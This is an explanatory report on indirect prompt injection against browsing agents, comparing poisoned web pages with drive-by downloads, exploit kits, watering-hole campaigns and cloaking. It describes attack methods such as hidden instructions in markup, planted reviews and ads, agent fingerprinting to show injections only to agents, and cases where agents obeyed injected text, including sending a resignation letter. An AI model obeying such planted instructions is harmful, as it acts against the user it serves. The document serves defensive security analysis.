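# Poisoned web pages and browsing agents: which defences against drive-by downloads carry over

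## What passive exposure is and how an agent reads a web page

A browsing agent is an AI system that opens web pages and acts on them to carry out a user's task, such as looking up train times, filling in a form, or comparing shops' offers and putting the best one in a basket. Most of the pages it opens come from strangers, who can design a page to harm whoever loads it. Web browsers faced the same risk from drive-by downloads, which are malware that arrives when the browser loads a page, without the user's consent or knowledge. An attacker can target an agent through text, by writing instructions into outside content in the hope that an AI system reading it will obey them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and a web page that carries such instructions is a poisoned page.

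The defences developed for browsers included shared lists of dangerous addresses, scanners, the removal of harmful pages, and fixes to the browser. Whether they would work for agents depends on how similar poisoned web pages are to drive-by downloads, which in turn depends on what an agent does with a page after fetching it.

### One task, from request to purchase

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a good electric kettle under a certain price and put it in the basket. The agent makes its decisions with a large language model, a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the agent as a loop around the model. The agent observes the current state, reasons about the next step, selects an action, carries it out through a tool such as a browser, and uses the outcome in its next decision.

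In the kettle example, the model's input begins with the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. The model will probably start with a search, and the results are added to the input. After the model picks a shop, the browser fetches the shop's page, and software converts the page into a form the model can take in and adds it to the input. The input now contains text from the developer, the user, the shop, and anyone else who can write on the shop's pages, such as customers who leave reviews and firms that buy advertising space. The model uses all of it to choose where to click next.

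*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar errand, shopping for a T-shirt. A planning model uses the page content to propose an action, such as adding the shirt to the cart. A separate model, which receives a description of the action but none of the raw page, then checks whether the action serves the user's goal. At the payment page, the agent stops and asks the user to complete the purchase. Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, calls the planning model "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection because it must read untrusted pages to do its job.

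An attacker needs only to get some text into that flow. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a user asks for help finding an apartment, and one listing contains text meant to make the AI recommend it whatever the user's criteria were. A planted product review could promote a kettle in the same way. The recommendation would look ordinary, so the user would have no particular reason to doubt it. Because the agent can also click, type and send, the damage may go well beyond a bad recommendation.

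### Why the model has no reliable boundary

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) were the first to describe indirect prompt injection. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves outside material, a stranger with no access to the model can still influence it by placing instructions where the application is likely to retrieve them. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They also tested the attack on real products. For example, the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read the current page, and when a user opened it, instructions on that page affected the model even if the user could not see them.

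The underlying weakness lies in how developers assemble the input. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) notes that many applications join developer instructions and third-party data in one natural-language context "without a reliable mechanism" to keep the two apart. SQL injection follows the same pattern: an attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. But SQL injection has a proper fix, the parameterised query. The programmer sends the command and the user's data separately, so the database engine can never treat the data as a command.

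David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models allow no such fix. According to the article, a model only ever predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Developers can train a model to prioritise some instructions, or mark outside text as data, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider with fewer privileges can manipulate into using its privileges on their behalf.

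Models do not obey everything they read. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from live web pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, under 2%. But there is no guarantee that a model will ignore an injection, even if it recognises the attack. In six of those 81 runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction and carried it out anyway. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing on a larger scale in *BrowseSafe++*, where they tested fifteen models twice on the same poisoned pages, once as detectors and once as agents with a task to complete. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page as an attack in the detection test.

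### Four views of the same page

A person looking at the kettle page sees a rendered picture with text, photographs, buttons and perhaps a banner advertisement. The agent receives the page in a form chosen by its developer, called the page view. There are four main kinds of page view.

| Page view | What the model receives | What a person sees that it loses | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markup | The page's HTML source, with tags and attributes | The content of images; the finished visual arrangement | Comments, metadata, hidden and off-screen text |
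| Plain text | The words alone | Layout, colour, images | Possibly text that the browser never displays, with no sign that it was hidden |
| Accessibility tree | A list of elements with their roles and labels, made for screen readers | Most styling and layout; which element covers which | Labels that sighted users do not see; off-screen elements |
| Screenshot | An image of the rendered page | Anything outside the captured area, until the agent scrolls | Little or nothing |

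Products differ in which view of a page they use. According to Kang and colleagues, the computer-use agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work mainly from screenshots, as does the open-source agent Skyvern. Browser Use, another open-source agent, parses the HTML, while the web-surfing component of Microsoft's AutoGen relies on the accessibility tree. OpenAI's browser ChatGPT Atlas also interpreted pages through the labels that support screen readers, according to the company's *Publishers and Developers FAQ*. OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas (*ChatGPT Atlas retirement*). Some systems convert pages to Markdown, which is close to plain text but keeps headings and links.

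The differences are large even for a simple page. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows an old wiki home page in three views. The heading is a few nested tags in the HTML, one line labelled "heading" and marked as visible in the accessibility tree, and large type in the screenshot. The gap is wider for a modern form. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), one field for entering a weight takes more than a hundred lines of HTML but only a few lines of accessibility tree. However, when the tree does not show correctly which element is on top, an agent may click on something behind an open dialog box, which a sighted person would not do.

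The screenshot comes closest to what the user would have seen, but developers choose views for task performance as well as for safety. In the experiments of *Read More, Think More* (2026), the more capable models did better with full HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker ones often did worse. If that holds, developers will have a reason to feed in more of the page as models improve, including the parts that people never see. Combining views does not avoid the problem, because, as *Mind the Web* (2025) notes, agents that use several offer an attacker more channels.

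An attack's success depends partly on which view of the page the model receives. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected were in places that a browser does not display, such as comments, metadata and response headers (technical information that a server sends ahead of a page). In their summarising test, models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with either HTML or a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% with the raw server response. They explain the higher rate with plain text by the loss of cues that would show an instruction to be out of place, which makes it look like any other sentence on the page.

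That explanation is plausible, but the figures support it less firmly than they seem to. The HTML and the raw responses were often too long for the models, which failed to produce a usable answer in 20% and 26% of runs respectively, so part of the apparent resistance comes from these failures. The snapshot is the better comparison because only 3.5% of its runs failed this way. The model may also not have received some injections at all, since an instruction in a response header reaches it only in the raw format. Chen and colleagues raise this problem about earlier benchmarks generally, since converting a page from one view to another can remove or alter the injection. They checked that every injection in their own collection appeared in all four of their views.

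### Passive exposure, defined

Passive exposure means encountering an attack in content during ordinary browsing, where the attacker sends the victim no message and the user takes no further step. For an agent, a further step is anything the user does after handing over the task. The agent's own clicks and page visits for the task are part of the browsing.

MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains widely used catalogues of attack techniques, reached a similar idea by starting from attacks on browsers. Its ATT&CK catalogue, which covers attacks on ordinary computer systems, includes an entry on drive-by compromise that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1189 Drive-by Compromise* reproduces. The entry covers adversaries who gain access "through a user visiting a website over the normal course of browsing", typically because scripts on the page find a vulnerable browser or plugin.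 In April 2025 MITRE added a matching entry to MITRE ATLAS, its catalogue for AI systems. The new entry keeps the wording about the user's visit and adds a second route, "an AI agent retrieving information from the web on behalf of a user". MITRE labels the technique's maturity "Demonstrated", whereas it labels some other entries "Realized". MITRE's catalogue of defences, D3FEND, links attacks to countermeasures through the files, processes and other objects that an attack touches, but its *Drive-by Compromise* entry for AI systems has no such objects attached yet.

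MITRE's browser entry is broader than passive exposure in that it includes attacks the user helps along by enabling scripts, dismissing a warning, or clicking "allow" on a request to send notifications. Passive exposure excludes those cases, as well as malicious downloads that the user approves. The distinction matters for defence because a warning can work at the point where the user has to act.

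Other related attacks differ in who acts and what they target. In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the prompt; MITRE D3FEND's *Direct* entry describes someone acting "as a user of the LLM", perhaps to make it produce harmful content. Phishing starts with a message and targets human judgement. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) distinguishes injection from both phishing and browser exploits because injection targets the agent working inside the browser. In training-data poisoning, the attacker plants material that a developer later uses to train a model. The damage is in the model before any user gives it a task, so cleaning up the web page afterwards would not help. A poisoned page, by contrast, can affect only an agent that reads it.

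### Hard cases

A malicious comment on an otherwise honest forum is still passive exposure. Greshake and colleagues listed social media posts among their "passive" delivery methods, and MITRE's browser entry likewise includes sites that let users insert content. Defence is harder here because the harmful text shares an address with a lot of harmless text.

**An advertisement** is also a passive exposure, as malicious advertising was for browsers. Whether the agent encounters it depends on the agent's page view. *Mind the Web* notes that agents that read only the page structure may miss images and advertisements. In the design Parker describes, Chrome withholds embedded frames unrelated to the task, so a banner shown to the user does not reach the model.

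**A search result can lure the agent.** Greshake and colleagues foresaw attackers using search optimisation to promote poisoned sites. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Clickbait* entry also covers content that baits an agent into pressing buttons, opening pages, or copying malicious code and running it. Most of this would count as trickery rather than a drive-by attack if a human visitor had to take those steps. It falls within the drive-by definition when an agent takes them, because the user does nothing and has no chance to stop at a step that looks suspicious. If the agent pauses for approval and the user grants it, the exposure was still passive, but the harm required the user's action. Giving the user that decision is a good part of the reason for building in the pause.

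**An email the agent was told to read** can carry an indirect prompt injection, but the exposure is not passive, because the attacker picked a recipient and sent a message. Greshake and colleagues class email as an "active" method for this reason. The danger is no smaller than with passive exposure. In one test, OpenAI's own automated attacker placed a message in an inbox, and when the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes an email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 and that worked half the time in testing. Such results are evidence of the model's weakness but provide little evidence about web defences, since a mail provider can inspect a message before delivery and nobody can do the same for the web as a whole.

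### The argument for reusing the browser defences

The case for protecting agents as browsers were protected needs five premises.

1. The attack arrives through an ordinary visit, so a defence that acts when the agent opens a page is in the right place.
2. The defender can obtain the page that the victim gets.
3. The defender can tell a harmful page from a harmless one.
4. Someone can list the harmful page, or remove it, at acceptable cost.
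5. Developers can repair the visitor's own weakness, so the other defences need only buy time.

The second premise is harder to meet with agents than with browsers, because a scanner can fetch exactly what the server sent to the victim and still miss the attack if it examines the screenshot while the agent works from the markup. The fifth premise determines how well the others have to hold. A blocklist that catches most attacks for a few weeks is useful if a fix is coming, but if David C is right that the model's confusion can't be completely fixed, the blocklist has to keep catching them for as long as people use agents.

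## Drive-by downloads and the exploit kit trade

A drive-by download worked in stages, and a defender who broke any one of them protected the visitor. The stages also let criminals specialise, with one writing the attack code, another supplying the visitors and a third supplying the malware. A poisoned page aimed at a browsing agent needs very few of these stages or specialists, so the attack costs a different amount and leaves different traces.

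### The infection chain

*All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us* (Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues at Google, 2008) recorded what happened when a browser opened millions of suspect pages. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) described a more commercial version of the same attack chain.

1. The victim opened an entry page, usually on a legitimate site that a criminal had broken into or could post on.
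2. The entry page loaded content from elsewhere, typically through an iframe, an HTML element that shows one web page inside another. Attackers often shrank the frame to zero pixels so that the site's owner would not notice it.
3. The frame sent the browser through a series of redirects, which hid the final destination.
4. The browser arrived at an exploit page. Software there checked the visitor's operating system, browser and plugins (add-ons such as Flash or Java) and chose an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a particular flaw.
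5. If the exploit worked, it made the browser fetch malware from a distribution site and run it.

In Google's tests, a malicious page downloaded eight programs on average, and the worst downloaded 60.

The fourth step was necessary because an exploit for one browser did not work on another. In 2007 the antivirus company Kaspersky described an attack page that sent Internet Explorer exploits to Internet Explorer and Firefox exploits to Firefox. Visitors with a rarer browser got a page that tried to trick them instead. If the visitor had no vulnerable software, the exploit failed and the chain ended.

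### Routes onto legitimate sites

Most entry pages belonged to people who did not want to infect anyone. In *The Ghost In The Browser*, Provos, McNamee and colleagues (2007) identified four ways attackers got harmful content onto such sites: breaking into the server, posting as a user, buying advertising, and controlling a widget the site had embedded. All four have counterparts for browsing agents, though some matter more than others.

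In one server break-in, intruders took over a forum and added two iframes to its copyright notice, so that every page of the forum attacked readers' computers. A test computer that visited ended up running more than 50 malicious programs. Unpatched software made such break-ins easy. Among the infected sites in the 2008 study that ran the Apache web server, 38% reported a version with known security holes.

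An intruder who can add a frame to a web page can also add text for agents to read. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments that tested whether a compromised website could get an agent to disclose its user's private information. Most injections on the live web, however, seem to involve no break-in. In their sample of the public web, Khodayari and colleagues attributed 80.6% of injections to the site's own operator, 17.6% to contributed content such as job advertisements, and 1.8% to comments and similar posts. They had no separate category for intruders, so the operators' share may include some hacked sites.

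User posts were dangerous to browsers when a site let visitors submit HTML without filtering it properly. Attackers used automated scripts to put thousands of posts with malicious iframes on bulletin boards. A site could stop this by accepting only plain text or by stripping frames and scripts. Neither fix protects agents, because a prompt injection is plain text.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested how much a short post could influence deep-research agents, which run many web searches and write a report with sources. For many topics, the same few Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles kept appearing in the agents' searches, so an attacker could reach many users by editing one page. The researchers did not change the live web, but altered search results before they reached three open-source agents. When a search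 returned a snippet with as few as 13 added words, 38–51% of the reports mentioned the product or business that the words promoted.

The added text was a recommendation, not a command, so it falls outside the strict definition of prompt injection. But it reached the agent the same way, and a filter that looks for instructions would not have caught it. Zhang and colleagues could not run the full attack on commercial systems without poisoning real pages. After early publicity about their work, a forum on medical supplements recognised that it was already a target of such manipulation and changed its moderation.

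Advertising gave attackers access to popular sites without a break-in. The Ghost In The Browser study followed one banner on a video site in December 2006. The site's advertising came from a large American company, whose code sent the browser to a second large company, then to a smaller one, then to a Russian one, and finally to a server full of exploits. Each company had resold the advertising space to the next, and the site's owner had in effect trusted all of them. By the 2008 study, half of the infections delivered by advertisements involved more than six redirects.

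Malicious advertisements accounted for 2% of infected sites, but 12% when sites were weighted by how often they appeared in Google's results, because advertisers prefer popular sites. A malicious advertisement could appear on thousands of sites almost at once and disappear just as quickly when the ad network removed it. After server break-ins, each site owner had to clean up separately.

*AdInject* (2025) used advertisements to deliver misleading content to agents. The attack still succeeded about half the time when the agent's prompt contained defences written with knowledge of it. That rate comes from benchmark tasks with 2025 agents and may be out of date. According to *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), platforms' guidelines mainly regulate what people see, and the new policies on AI mostly require advertisers and sellers to disclose AI-generated content. These rules seldom cover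 text meant to manipulate an AI reader.

Attackers can also target AI systems that review advertisements. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page with hidden text meant to make an automated reviewer approve it. The team knew of no confirmed case of this working on a deployed reviewer.

Widgets could turn harmful years after a site had installed them. One web page had used a free visitor counter since June 2002, and in 2006 the counter's script began to attack everyone who opened the page, although the page's owner had changed nothing. A shop that loads its chatbot from another company's server relies on outside code in the same way, and *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) uses this example to illustrate supply-chain attacks. If the chatbot's script were compromised, it could insert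 text that targets visiting agents as easily as a frame that targets browsers.

Sometimes the widget itself is the target. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) examined chatbots on 100 websites and found that 13 of them repeated specific details from customer reviews. This shows that a reviewer can get text into a shop's AI system without access to its server. The researchers planted no text, so the study doesn't demonstrate a successful attack.

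### How many pages carried them

The 2008 study is still the best account of drive-bys near their height. From January to October 2007, Google's system scanned billions of pages for suspicious features, such as frames in odd places or heavily disguised scripts. It then opened 66.5 million addresses in an unpatched copy of Internet Explorer on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that could be wiped after each visit. The system counted a page as malicious if the visit changed the machine in suspicious ways and at least one antivirus program flagged something the page had sent.

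By this test, 3.4 million addresses on 181,699 sites launched drive-by downloads. The true number was probably higher, because Provos and colleagues kept the workload manageable by setting the first filter at a level that caught only about 60% of malicious pages.

About 1.3% of Google searches returned at least one malicious address, though a user could be infected only by choosing that result with a vulnerable browser. Of the million addresses that appeared most often in search results, about 6,000 belonged to sites that had been malicious at some point during the study, and these addresses were spread evenly through the ranking. Adult pages were more likely than others to be infected, but most infected pages were in other categories, so a user who avoided disreputable sites was still exposed.

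### A division of labour

Running a drive-by campaign alone meant finding browser flaws, writing exploits, attracting visitors, keeping servers online, and making money from the infected machines. Exploit kits divided this work between the kit's author, who wrote and updated the exploits, and the customers, who supplied the visitors and the malware. The earliest kit that Grier and colleagues mention, MPack, dates from 2006. By 2012 customers could buy the software or rent a server with everything already installed.

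| Offer | What it included | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix licence | Kit software for use on one domain | $400 in November 2009; later versions from $2,200 |
| Blackhole rental | A ready-made server, domain registration, updates to the exploits, and support | $50 for an hour to $500 for a month |
| SellMeYourTraffic | Visitors of any quality, bought from website owners | $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand visits |
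| Traffbiz | Visitors from Russia, bought from website owners | $1.60 per thousand visits |

Unlike the kits, the last two services bought visitors, sent them to a Blackhole server, and sold the resulting installations, so a customer only had to supply the malware and pay. Website owners who joined Traffbiz added a short piece of code that displayed a banner. For visitors in Russia, the banner started a redirect to the exploits.

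Blackhole's control panels showed customers how many visitors they had infected. Grier and colleagues used screenshots of these panels to estimate the kit's success rate at 9–14%, a figure they call anecdotal. At the prices charged for visitors, each infected machine would cost about half a cent to three cents in traffic, not counting the rent for the kit. This cost estimate is rough because the screenshots and the prices describe different batches of visitors.

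The study measured the kits' market shares using about 77,000 malicious addresses from Safe Browsing, Google's blocklist. Blackhole accounted for 29% of them. According to the paper's summary, nine kits accounted for 92% of the addresses, but the detailed breakdown links identifiable kits to only a little over 47% of the entry domains. The largest of its ten groups, with 49% of the entry domains, consists of links that led straight to a malware file, with no sign of which kit, if any, was involved. Kits therefore supplied at least about half of the trade, and possibly much more.

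The market was still concentrated enough for many criminals to use one author's work. The drive-bys in the study installed at least 32 families of malware, including fake antivirus programs and software that stole banking passwords. Many installed droppers, which download further malware for other criminals who pay for access. Criminals could therefore sell access to an infected computer again, which helped pay for the earlier steps in the chain.

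### Short-lived exploit pages, long-lived entry pages

Grier and colleagues estimated how long each domain was in use from DNS records, which log lookups of the network address behind a domain name. The median was 2.5 hours for domains with exploit pages and 44 days for entry domains.

The 44-day figure measures how long people were looking up a domain, not how long it was infected, and the records covered at most 60 days. It is good evidence that most entry domains were established websites, but we cannot use it to estimate how quickly the owners cleaned them up.

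Other evidence suggests that attackers kept entry pages and replaced the exploit pages behind them. The frames on the forum with the altered copyright notice pointed to a different domain each month from October to December 2006. In the 2012 data, 43% of entry domains led to more than one exploit domain. Grier and colleagues attribute this mainly to blocklists and takedowns, although some owners of entry pages may have been selling visitors to several customers. The researchers conclude that defenders would protect more people by looking for entry pages than by tracking exploit domains.

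A poisoned page attack gives defenders only one page to find, and that page can last a long time. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on web pages in October 2025, then checked archived copies of those pages. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection. This figure overstates how long a typical injection survives, because a search on a single date is more likely to catch long-lived ones. When the team reloaded pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary HTML elements were gone, in some cases because a listing had expired. Site owners had placed most of these injections themselves, so nobody was trying to remove them. An injection that stole money would presumably attract more attention.

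### What changes when the attack is only text

By 2012, 99.8% of entry pages led to an exploit on a different domain. In 2007, about a sixth of distribution sites were also the entry page. But even attackers who used one site for both needed working exploit code and a malware file to deliver. A poisoned page needs neither, because the whole attack can be a few sentences on a page that the agent was going to read anyway.

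This removes most of the costs in the kit trade. The attacker does not need to rent exploits or replace domains every few hours, and one who posts on a busy forum does not need to pay for visitors. Attackers who use their own sites still have to attract agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) reports two campaigns, documented by the security company Zscaler, in which attackers manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their pages.

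The attacker may also get less for the money. Malware usually stayed on a computer after the visit, so the attacker could rent out or resell the access. A hijacked agent typically gives the attacker influence over one task, limited to what the user has allowed the agent to do. That influence could be very valuable if the agent can make payments, but it is harder to resell. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) similarly explains that serious attacks have been scarce so far because injection used to be difficult and hijacked AI systems often could not carry out harmful actions reliably. Google expects more attacks as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

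Attempting a prompt injection takes less skill than attempting a drive-by download did. Exploit kits let customers attack browsers without understanding their flaws, but someone with that understanding had to write the kit. Anyone can copy an injection, and many people evidently do, since 54 templates accounted for 95% of the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed. Google likewise found mostly simple attempts, many of them apparently pranks or experiments by individual site owners.

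Making an injection work reliably is harder. Injections succeeded less than 2% of the time in Khodayari and colleagues' summarising test, well below Blackhole's 9–14%, though the figures are not really comparable because one comes from a laboratory task and the other from criminals' real visitors. Blackhole still had the advantage of inspecting each visitor before choosing an exploit, whereas an injected forum comment has to work on whatever model and page view it encounters. Blackhole's customers could also see their success rate and adjust, while someone who posts a comment often can't tell whether any agent obeyed it.

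Defenders' biggest loss in the move from drive-by downloads to attacks on browsing agents is traceability. In the 2008 study, 181,699 infected sites led to only 9,340 distribution sites, one of which had more than 21,000 infected sites pointing to it. A defender who found such a distribution site could work backwards to thousands of infected pages. The distribution sites were also concentrated, with 95% of them on 210 networks. Customers of the same exploit kit used different domains but kept the same format for the rest of the web address, which let Grier and colleagues tell kits apart.

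A page that contains only an injection gives investigators little evidence of this kind. Opening it on a test machine starts no new program and need not contact a second server. Two pages with the same wording may have the same author, or one author may have copied the other. Some attacks still need a destination for the money or data. Unit 42 found injections that directed agents to fraudulent payment links, which investigators can follow and block. An injection meant only to get a favourable recommendation has no such link, so defenders have to recognise the text itself.

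## Attacks shown only to chosen visitors: watering holes and cloaking

Investigators can recognise an injection only if they can obtain the page that carries it. Anyone can open a public web page, but the server may send different content to different visitors. Attackers who targeted browsers relied on this for years, sending harmless pages to any visitor that looked like a security scanner. Others avoided detection by compromising small sites that only their intended victims were likely to visit.

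### Three campaigns

In a watering-hole attack, the attacker plants malware on a site that the intended victims already visit. Symantec's *The Elderwood Project* explains that the name comes from predators, which can wait at a watering hole because their prey has to come there to drink. Symantec's example is the website of Amnesty International Hong Kong, whose visitors are mostly interested in human rights there. Someone who wants to spy on those people can break into one site instead of finding and emailing each of them.

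**VOHO** (2012) was one of the first large campaigns of this kind. The attackers broke into ten legitimate sites. The security company RSA withheld the sites' names, but Krebs on Security (2012) identified several from cached server logs, including the Carter Center, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, a county government in Maryland and a Massachusetts bank. *Hidden Lynx* (Doherty, Gegeny and colleagues, 2013) suggests that the attackers probably read the hacked servers' access logs to see who visited before attacking any visitors.

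The hacked pages silently redirected visitors to a Toronto curling website. Code there checked for Windows and Internet Explorer, then tried an exploit that installed a remote-access Trojan, which lets an intruder control the computer. RSA counted 32,160 redirected computers at 731 organisations. Of those computers, 3,934 (12%) downloaded the exploit files, which RSA took as a sign of successful infection.

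Choosing particular sites was only a rough way to reach the intended victims. According to a Threatpost article republished by Vulners, most infections were on corporate networks and consumers' computers, and only a small fraction were in government, defence and finance. The attackers gave a second Trojan only to selected victims in the defence industry. Doherty and colleagues point out that investigators were less likely to find the servers controlling this Trojan, because the widely distributed one was much more conspicuous.

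The campaign began on June 25 and paused on July 10, when Microsoft patched the flaw it was using. It resumed on July 16 with a Java exploit and ended two days later, when an administrator took the curling site's server down. RSA first warned the public in late July, after the attack had ended.

The iPhone campaign that Google described in 2019 lasted much longer. Google's Threat Analysis Group found a small collection of hacked websites that installed monitoring software on visitors' iPhones. Schneier on Security's *Massive iPhone Hack Targets Uyghurs* (2019) links the campaign to surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. It also quotes Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown software flaws, as saying "There was no target discrimination". Any visiting iPhone was a target, so the attackers apparently selected victims only by choosing which sites to use. Project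 Zero estimated that the sites had thousands of visitors a week.

*In-the-wild iOS Exploit Chain 1* (Beer, 2019) dates the earliest of the campaign's five sets of exploits to about September 2016. The newest set used two flaws that Apple had not yet fixed, and Google gave Apple seven days to fix them, according to a companion post (Beer, 2019). Apple released the patch on February 7, 2019. If the 2016 date is right, the campaign ran for more than two years before Google found it.

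This campaign stayed hidden longer than VOHO even though it did not single out visitors. An investigator could have triggered the attack by opening one of the pages on an iPhone, but few would have had a reason to do so. A scanner that used Internet Explorer on Windows, as Google's did in 2007, would not have triggered the iPhone exploits. A defender can therefore miss a harmful page that the server sends to everyone by opening it with a device or browser that the exploit does not target.

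The attacks on Ukrainian websites in 2025 and 2026 filtered their visitors. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an iPhone exploit kit that Google first saw in February 2025, when it captured part of an attack by a surveillance company's customer. That summer, the same code appeared in a hidden frame on many hacked Ukrainian sites, from sellers of industrial equipment to local services. The server delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one geographic area. Google attributes these attacks to UNC6353, its label for a suspected Russian espionage group.

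Google collected only some of the exploits before the Ukrainian server shut down. It obtained the complete kit at the end of the year, after criminals had put it on many fake Chinese finance sites that attacked iPhones regardless of location. In one case the criminals had left in the developers' internal names for the exploits. The difference suggests that filtering visitors can hide much of an attack from investigators, although the server's early shutdown also played a part.

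UNC6353 then returned with a new set of exploits called DarkSword. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) dates this second campaign from at least December 2025 to March 2026. The hacked sites included an appeals court and a news agency covering the Donbas region. The exploits ran only on certain versions of the iPhone's software. They stole passwords, messages and cryptocurrency wallets, then deleted their own files, probably within minutes.

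Lookout's *Attackers Wielding DarkSword Threaten iOS Users* (2026) explains how the mobile security company found the campaign. Its researchers searched for domains resembling the one Google had linked to the earlier attacks, and found one with a similar name and the same registrar and registration date. That domain led them to the court's website, which had also carried the earlier kit. Google had already seen other attackers use DarkSword in late 2025.

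Reused code helped Google connect these attacks, and reused infrastructure helped Lookout. A poisoned page may provide neither clue. Its wording might still help identify the attacker, but only someone who receives the version with the injection can see it.

### How cloaking kept scanners out

Cloaking means serving a clean page to scanners and a harmful one to victims. Legitimate sites also vary their content, for example by sending a simpler layout to phones, so a difference between two copies of a page does not prove an attack.

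By 2011 cloaking was a growing problem for Google's Safe Browsing system, which was showing about 3 million malware warnings a day (Google, *Four Years of Web Malware*, 2011). *Trends in Circumventing Web-Malware Detection* (Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, 2011) examines how attackers avoided detection, using four years of Google's data on about 160 million pages and 8 million sites (eWeek, *Google Analyzes Malware Activity for Attackers' Tactics*, 2011). More and more malicious sites were using IP cloaking, in which a server recognises a scanner by its network address and sends it a clean page. Two of the Google researchers said that the company had responded by making its scanners' traffic resemble that of ordinary users (quoted in Dark Reading, *Google Report*).

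Criminals could buy cloaking software. For *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues obtained the ten cloaking packages discussed most on underground forums, priced from $167 to $13,188. Four came with lists of IP addresses that should not be shown the harmful page. Three of those lists matched one sold by a subscription service for $350 a year, which was updated twice a day and covered 54,166 addresses, mostly of search engines' crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically). The fourth listed more than 51 million addresses, including those of 30 security companies, several universities and many cloud providers.

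Some packages also checked a visitor's history. Two showed the malicious page to each address only once within a set period, so an investigator who returned during that period would get the clean version.

To detect cloaking, the researchers built a crawler that opened each page as 11 different visitors, including Google's crawler and a phone on a mobile network, and compared the results. In a test on labelled pages, it wrongly flagged 0.9% of the harmless pages and missed 18% of the cloaked ones. The true miss rate may be somewhat lower, because some of the shops labelled as cloaked had gone offline or had never cloaked.

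The team then ran the crawler on search results for luxury goods and on advertisements for weight-loss products and mobile apps. It found cloaking in 11.7% of the search results and 4.9% of the advertisements. Scammers favour these topics, so cloaking was presumably much rarer on the web as a whole. The table gives the share of cloaked pages that relied on each check.

| What the site checked | Cloaked search results | Cloaked advertisements |
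|---|---|---|
| Whether the browser ran JavaScript | 22.4% | 49.6% |
| Whether the visitor was Google's crawler | 14.3% | 20.7% |
| Whether the visitor had clicked on the page | 10.6% | 18.0% |
| Whether the visitor had arrived from another page | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| Whether the visitor was using a phone | 4.9% | 8.5% |

These checks are fairly crude. Invernizzi and colleagues note that the sellers had no reason to develop better checks while simple ones worked. A browsing agent would pass most of them because it typically runs JavaScript in a real browser, clicks on things, and often arrives from a search. Cloaked scams built for people would therefore often show an agent the harmful page, unless its network address was on the cloaker's blocklist.

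### Whether sites can recognise agents

An attacker targeting agents would use cloaking to send the clean page to people as well as to scanners. *A Whole New World* (2025) argues that a site could do this by fingerprinting its visitors, or identifying them by a combination of details such as screen size, fonts and browser plugins. The attacker would not need to hide the injection within the page, because no person would receive that version. A site owner or moderator who opened the page to investigate a complaint would find nothing wrong.

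*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) provides the best evidence that websites can identify browsing agents. The researchers built a website that recorded visitors' browser details and behaviour, then had seven agents and a group of people book flights, shop and use a forum there. Browser details were of limited use because several agents shared the same ones, but typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from one another. The researchers' system detected all seven agents, while the bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites, detected only one.

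The experiment involved few agents on a single purpose-built site, and developers could change how their agents type and scroll. But it shows that sites can recognise agents, and in this test researchers did so much better than a widely used commercial service. The commercial tools will probably improve, because honest sites also want to recognise agents. Kang and colleagues, who study how to attribute visits to particular agents, cite a 2026 announcement by the company Fingerprint of a product that detects AI assistants.

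A site that could tell one agent from another could serve each a different injection. Attackers would then regain the advantage that Blackhole had from inspecting each visitor first. They would still need an injection that worked, and the *FP-Agent* experiment tested only whether a site could recognise agents.

No watering-hole attack on browsing agents appears to have been documented in the wild. The closest cases are the two campaigns that Zscaler reported, in which attackers used search rankings to lure agents to their own pages. A watering-hole attacker would instead compromise a site that the chosen agents already used.

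The main techniques for such an attack exist. Zhang and colleagues' work on deep-research agents suggests that an attacker can predict some of what agents will read, and Wang and colleagues showed that a site can recognise agents. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has combined these techniques, particularly because a survey of archived pages covers only what each site sent to the archive's crawler.

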